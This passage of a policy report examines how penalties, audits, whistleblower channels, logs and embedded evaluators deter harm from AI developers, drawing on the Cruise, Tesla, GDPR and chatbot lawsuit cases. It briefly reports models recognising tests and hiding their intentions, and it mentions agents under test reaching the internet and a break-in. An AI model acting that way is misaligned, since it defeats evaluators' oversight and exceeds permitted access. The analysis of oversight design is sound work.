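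Meta provides a rough comparison, because no bereaved family had brought a similar case over its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks Meta restricted what the chatbots would discuss with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. The timing is consistent with Meta reacting either to bad publicity or to the fear of becoming the next defendant. If publicity was the reason, Character.AI and OpenAI might also have changed without being sued. If fear of a lawsuit was the reason, Meta's changes are an example of general deterrence.

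OpenAI's legal trouble continued after it introduced the new controls. Florida sued the company and Altman on June 1, 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing the risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. The claims include negligence and strict liability, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to the trade site PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot. There seems to be no good study of whether parental controls or age limits have made chatbots safer for teenagers, who can lie about their age or use a chatbot without an account.

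### Losing permission to drive

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Nobody at Cruise had intended that, and it may not have occurred to anyone that a car would do it.

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was less accidental than the dragging itself. Its staff met officials the following day but did not tell them about it, though more than 100 employees already knew. Staff had tried to show the full video, and a law firm that Cruise hired attributed the failure to explain it to poor leadership and bad judgement, not a plan to deceive. On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe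 and that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do.

Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service in every other state, although only California had suspended its permits. In November it changed the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash, and its chief executive resigned. It then cut about a quarter of its staff.

The penalties for incomplete or false reporting came later:

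| Consequence for Cruise | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in Cruise's budget by its owner, General Motors | January 2024 | About $1 billion |
| Penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| Penalty from the federal road safety regulator | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine for a false report | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The penalties add up to about $2.1 million, less than 0.25% of the budget cut. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman at least $8 million. It had grounded its fleet, fixed the software and replaced its chief executive before it paid any of the penalties, so the money is unlikely to explain much of what it did.

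The effect of losing the permits is harder to separate from the effect of the damage to Cruise's reputation. The suspension was front-page news, and Cruise said it had stopped operating elsewhere to rebuild public trust. Losing a permit also prevents harm by taking cars off the road, even if nobody becomes more careful. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company, and blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

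Before trial, Tesla turned down a $60 million offer to settle a lawsuit over a 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida. The jury then awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla appealed after the trial judge upheld the award. If Tesla cared only about money and expected either to win or to lose about that much, refusing the offer made sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25 percent. It may also have refused to avoid encouraging other claimants.

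The verdict didn't cause Tesla's main safety change, which came earlier. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. After the verdict, it settled some other Autopilot cases, which compensates victims but doesn't change the cars.

A clearer response followed a threat to Tesla's licences. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had accused the company of misleading buyers with the name Autopilot. In December 2025 a judge recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to correct its marketing before any suspension took effect. Tesla dropped Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and in February the department said it would not suspend the licences. But Tesla also had a commercial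 motive, since drivers who wanted automatic steering now had to pay for its more expensive system.

### Data protection and a higher maximum

No legislature raised the maximum penalty during any of these cases, so they show how companies reacted to particular threats but not what further effect a higher maximum would have had. Comparing states doesn't help much either, because OpenAI offers much the same chatbot in Florida and California, even though Florida is asking for up to four times as much per violation.

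Europe raised its maximum privacy fines steeply when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In the United Kingdom, the maximum rose from £500,000 to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside technology providers, many of which collect visitors' personal data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer providers for visitors from the EU.

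By the end of 2018, the overall drop had disappeared, though the maximum fine had not fallen. The drop lasted only among advertising providers, the group that regulators were examining most closely. Website owners may have feared the new maximum until they noticed how few fines regulators were imposing. But the GDPR also changed the rules, and some owners may have gone back to a provider once its product complied.

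Good causal studies of individual GDPR fines are scarce. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) found that companies' share prices fell by about 1 percent on average in the days after a fine. The loss in market value was usually far larger than the fine. Investors may have worried about the company's reputation, further fines or the cost of complying. The study doesn't show whether the companies handled personal data more carefully afterwards.

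Regulators often combine a fine with an order, and the order can give a company more reason to change. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million at the end of 2021, under a related law, because refusing cookies on its sites took more clicks than accepting them. It also ordered Google to make refusing as easy within three months or pay €100,000 for each day it was late. Google owed the €150 million whatever it did next, but it could avoid the daily payments by changing its sites. It began adding a "Reject all" button in April 2022. However, the regulator could tell Google what to change because Google had designed those sites deliberately, and a judge can't order a company to stop having lapses in the same way.

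OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get back into the Italian market, almost 20 months before Italy fined it, though it may also have hoped to avoid fines elsewhere in Europe. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data, and a question about the user's age. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which the company said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the period in question. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

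Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg could see companies' behaviour change within a week and then change back because anyone can load a website and count its trackers. Outsiders can't see how well OpenAI isolates its test agents or how quickly its staff respond to an alert. When a regulator first imposes a large fine on an AI developer, researchers will need its competitors' internal records from before and after the fine to find out whether those companies became more careful.

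## How should enforcement be designed if most AI harms are unintended?

A larger fine is only one of the tools a legislature has, and it suits some kinds of failure better than others.

| Tool | Calculated shortcut | Lapse | Unforeseeable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty after a harm | Works if the company can pay and expects to get caught | Works only if it leads the company to buy better checks beforehand | Adds little care, though the company may do less of the activity |
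| Random audits and outside tests | Make skipping a precaution riskier | Find the lapse before anyone gets hurt | Sometimes reveal the danger |
| Preserved logs | Help prove who knew what | Help show which check failed | Let other companies learn from it |
| Protected whistleblowers | Work well, because somebody knows | Seldom help, because nobody noticed | Seldom help |
| Compulsory durable precautions | Turn a skipped precaution into a breach | Work well | Limits on access can contain some surprises |
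| Compensation and research funds | Have little effect | Have little effect | Pay victims and make the next failure easier to foresee |

### Making shortcuts unprofitable

To deter a calculated shortcut, a fine has to exceed the developer's gain divided by its chance of having to pay the fine. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue gained about $3.85 million by launching a model a week early. If it had a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed $19.25 million.

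Inspections can't make up for a fine smaller than the saving, because the chance of paying can't go above 100 percent. California's $1 million maximum wouldn't deter this developer even if the state caught it every time. An earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum, which would have deterred it at any chance of paying above 38.5 percent. Amendments cut the maximum to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same arithmetic supports keeping severe penalties wherever profits are very high or detection is bound to stay low.

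Regulators can't easily see how much a company saved by breaking a rule. A fine that grows with each day of the violation comes closer to matching that amount, since the gain from an early launch also grows daily. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside audits of frontier developers. Developers that didn't comply would owe up to $1 million a day, according to the news site ArcaMax. At the maximum rate, a week's violation would cost $7 million, so the expected fine would exceed the $3.85 million gain if the chance of paying were above 55 percent.

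Raising that chance requires people. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, relies heavily on others to report breaches. It takes complaints from the public, from companies that build on someone else's model and from whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), published on a Czech site, advises companies that for now they have more to fear from a complaint than from a random audit.

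Outsiders can seldom complain about a shortcut that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but a random audit can find it. Random audits also waste visits, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which environmental inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of factories about twice as often as a comparison group. The inspectors cited more violations at the factories they visited more often, but average pollution there hardly changed. When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they had concentrated on the worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish. Most of the extra visits went to other factories.

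A regulator could audit some deployers at random and aim its remaining audits at those it suspects. Frontier developers are few enough that it could audit them all, picking at random which releases or days of logs to examine.

The accuracy of audits also depends on who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported that a plant was just within the pollution limits when it wasn't. In a second experiment by the same economists, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, a central fund paid them, and other people rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became far more truthful, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this, but it would need enough independent auditors to assign. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that there is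 no real enforcement if the only experts able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies.

Unlike a factory, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. According to LaCasse, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested and will work to hide their intentions. An auditor who only runs tests may see the model at its best, so auditors also need logs of its ordinary use.

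The law can require companies to keep such logs for a fixed period and treat a missing log as a breach in itself. Without the second rule, a company that fears liability has a reason to record less, as Arlen's argument about monitoring implies. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a chatbot's logs contain its users' conversations. Auditors could work from samples with the names removed, though they would then miss some problems.

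Whistleblowers are a less expensive way to detect violations. If a manager tells an engineer to skip a test, the engineer knows about it immediately. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for such people. In California, amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, which leaves a gap if contractors do the testing or review the outputs. Companies worry that whistleblowers will leak trade secrets or misunderstand what they saw, which is a reason to have whistleblowers report to a regulator rather than the press.

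### Finding lapses before they hurt anyone

To prevent lapses, a regulator can require precautions that don't depend on anyone's memory, and penalise a company for lacking them even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, it could require that an agent under test have no internet access unless a named person has allowed it. An inspector can check this in an afternoon. The fine can be low enough for even a small deployer to pay.

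But such rules go out of date. A legislature might require a safeguard that turns out not to work, and companies might install it and give the risk no further thought. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma, because rules made too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions and gives the government ways to check them. This approach seems right for problems that researchers are still working on, such as how to detect a deceptive model. It is less convincing for a retry limit or an alert screen, where engineers have known for years what works. A rule can also specify the required result and let the company choose the method.

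Human review is harder, because no rule can make a person pay attention. But an inspector could test whether people do by running a drill, planting a fake alert and timing how long staff take to act on it. If OpenAI had failed such a drill in May 2026, it might have rewritten its instructions to staff before the real alert on June 27. At Kenwood High School, a drill with a cancelled alert would have shown whether the principal could tell that it was cancelled. Drills take up staff time, and too many of them teach people to assume that the next alert is fake.

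Near misses reveal lapses without harming anyone, but an SB 53 amendment narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. In November 2026, however, California's own advisers proposed wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

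### Paying for surprises

Victims of an unforeseeable failure still need money, so liability is worth having for compensation even where it can't encourage more care.

Since the 1980s, the United States has had a fund that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and part of the money could go to research into new risks. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

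A common fund gives each company less reason to be careful, and companies would try to pass off ordinary carelessness as bad luck. A legislature could limit this by making the developer prove that nobody could have foreseen the harm, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for undiscoverable defects. It could also publish each case where a developer proves this, and deny the defense to later companies with the same failure. Companies would then have to read about one another's accidents, which would make them more careful than punishment would.

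### Persuasion first

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that when a company has forgotten a precaution, the regulator should first tell it to fix the problem rather than fine it. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the wide base. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. The regulator returns to milder measures once the company cooperates.

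Most companies comply when the regulator starts with advice, partly because they mean to and partly because they know severe sanctions could follow. Severe sanctions therefore matter even though the regulator seldom uses them, because an uncooperative company could otherwise ignore the advice. But a regulator that had only severe sanctions would hesitate to use them on a forgetful company, and the company would learn to hide its mistakes. California followed this pattern with Tesla, giving the company time to correct its marketing before a licence suspension took effect.

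The approach fits lapses well because a company that has been warned can no longer say it didn't notice the risk. If it does nothing, its next breach is much closer to a calculated shortcut and deserves a heavier penalty.

The EU already has most of an enforcement pyramid for general-purpose models. The AI Office can ask for documents, evaluate a model, order corrections, impose a fine and have the model taken off the market, as 高 lists. SB 53 has far fewer steps, and a developer that regards its fines as a cost of doing business faces no heavier sanction under that law.

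Schell-Busey and colleagues found that a mix of enforcement methods deters companies. They link this finding to responsive regulation and to "pulling levers", a strategy in which police warn gangs that they will respond to further violence with every available sanction. But the studies they combined didn't test a pyramid against a flat system of fines. Braithwaite himself wrote in 2016 that which mixture to use, and exactly how to combine punishment with persuasion, still needed research.

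Critics of persuasion worry about capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. An official who spends years in friendly talks with five companies, and may hope to work for one of them, might never impose anything harsher than a warning letter. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. This makes quiet deals harder, though AI developers would object to showing outsiders their security arrangements.

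Delay may be the more serious problem for AI. A company can promise improvements for months and release two new models in the meantime. Fixed deadlines would help, as would a rule that lets the regulator go straight to its most severe sanctions when the possible harm is very large. Starting with advice makes sense for a school with a badly designed alert screen, but not for a developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers.

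### Who would do the inspecting?

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the European unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. McNeil wrote three days later that the AI Office was adding 38 people. It isn't clear whether these were in addition to the 36, but the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030.

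The Commission doesn't seem to publish a separate budget for the unit. If each person costs €150,000 a year, 40 people cost €6 million a year and 160 would cost €24 million. A €15 million fine would pay for the present unit for two and a half years. The newspaper also found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

More staff wouldn't solve every problem, because the Act generally exempts a company's testing of a model before release. This made the Hugging Face break-in an unclear case for the AI Office. Most deployers answer to national regulators instead. According to 高, only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point to the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

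In California, SB 53 incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, according to a California Senate budget paper. The agency also handles disaster recovery, emergency communications and earthquake safety, so neither figure is a good measure of its AI work. New York's RAISE Act creates a dedicated oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

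If a government is not equipped to enforce a law, raising the fines will not fix that. Since 2023, for example, New York City has regulated software that helps employers choose whom to hire. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75 percent of calls about such software to the city's helpline were misrouted, according to Braidwood (2026), the chief executive of GLACIS, a company with a commercial interest in AI compliance.

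### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Several proposals from 2026 would raise certainty by giving outsiders more access to developers' work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30 by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators working inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

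An embedded evaluator could catch failures that an annual audit would miss. One might have seen OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May 2026, two months before the break-in, and asked why the tests were still running. Anthropic says it has started working with such evaluators. But a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

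The Great American AI Act would leave testing to private verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the US Commerce Department. The verifiers would report to the center at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous product. Congress could instead pay the center to run the tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects that the necessary tests don't exist yet and hopes that private verifiers will develop them.

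The testers' power matters as much as who employs them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not stop a release, whereas Anthropic's proposal eight days later would have let the government block one, on the model of aviation regulation. It adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs in order to work has yet to be built. Aviation also offers a warning, because the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

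David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but firms making small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.025 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion, 1 percent at one with $500 million, and all of it at a startup with $5 million.

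A threshold such as SB 53's $500 million mostly addresses this concern, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such thresholds spare them. They may be right, since a large customer can demand the same paperwork from its suppliers. Exempting small companies also worries safety advocates, because anyone can download and modify some small models.

Others fear that the labs will write rules to suit themselves. Senator Hawley told the September hearing that AI executives say they would love regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. This criticism seems stronger than Sacks's, but it bears more on who writes the tests and appoints the evaluators than on whether to have them. If the regulator appointed the evaluators, paid them from a levy and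 moved them between companies every few years, developers would have less influence over them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar with the inspectors it stations at power plants.

The industry group NetChoice told ArcaMax that the draft bill's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Safety groups dislike a clause that would override state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a ceiling, as Roll Call reported. If Congress passed the audits with that clause and then underfunded the federal center, the chance of detection could fall.

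### Doubling the fine or doubling the inspections

Suppose a regulator gets an extra €10 million a year and can use it to support either a doubled maximum fine or twice as many inspections. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- There are 1,000 companies, and each has to run a safety test every year.
- The regulator now inspects 200 of them, chosen at random, at €50,000 each. Inspectors always notice a missing test, and the company then runs it late.
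- The regulator always imposes the maximum fine, which is now €2 million.
- A company that skips the test launches sooner. The gain is spread evenly between nothing and €2 million, and the company keeps it even if it has to run the test later.
- Companies know the fine and the chance of inspection, and care only about the average outcome.
- Of the 1,000 companies, 300 can't pay more than €2 million. Their gains from skipping are spread in the same way.
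- One in ten companies that mean to run the test forgets.
- If the fine doubles, the whole €10 million goes on lawyers, because companies fight larger fines harder. If inspections double, it pays for 200 more of them.

| | Now | Double the fine | Double the inspections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that decide to run the test | 200 | 340 | 400 | 680 |
| Of these, companies that forget | 20 | 34 | 40 | 68 |
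| Tests run late, after an inspection | 164 | 139 | 256 | 155 |
| Total tests run | 344 | 445 | 616 | 767 |
| Extra public cost | – | €10 million | €10 million | €20 million |

Doubling inspections leads to 171 more tests than doubling the fine. Most of the difference comes from inspectors finding missing tests and getting them run, including some the company had forgotten. The rest comes from companies that a larger fine doesn't affect because they couldn't pay it. If every company could pay and inspectors never got missing tests run, both policies would lead to 360 tests, as Becker's formula predicts.

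The assumption about lawyers favours inspections. If the larger fine cost nothing to enforce, the regulator would save €10 million by choosing it, and each of the 171 additional tests would cost the public about €58,000. Late tests also prevent less harm than tests before a launch. On the other hand, the example assumes that companies know the size of the fine, but many managers badly underestimate it. In this example, a legislature would do best to double both, provided the tests were worth the money.

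### What regulators should record

*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as partly a way to generate evidence for later laws. To produce that evidence, regulators need to record every inspection, including those that find nothing, as well as the fines they impose. They also need to record whether they chose each company at random or because they suspected it. Otherwise, a rise in recorded breaches could just mean that inspectors had got better at picking targets.

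For each breach or harm, regulators should record when the company first knew of the risk, which precaution was missing and whether somebody had decided to leave it out. Researchers could then sort the cases into shortcuts, lapses and surprises, and see whether a larger fine reduced only the shortcuts. The record should also give the maximum penalty at the time, the amount imposed, the amount the company paid and the dates of each. Regulators should count injuries and losses as well as breaches, and collect some measure of use, such as the number of hours agents ran. Nobody has a measure of use for AI-assisted court filings.

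Daniel Ho of Stanford University has urged lawmakers to supplement pre-release testing with adverse-event reporting, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Doctors and drug companies already report side effects this way. Such reporting would reveal harms that no test had looked for, but people report more when a product is in the news, so the counts need careful interpretation.

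A regulator can also learn more by randomizing. It could send a letter stating the duties and maximum fine to half of all deployers, chosen at random, and inspect a random sample of both halves a year later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of companies in breach from 20 to 15 percent, it would have to inspect about 900 in each half. That is feasible for hospitals or schools, but there are too few frontier developers. For them, the regulator could plant alerts and compare how quickly each company's staff responded before and after the first large fine.
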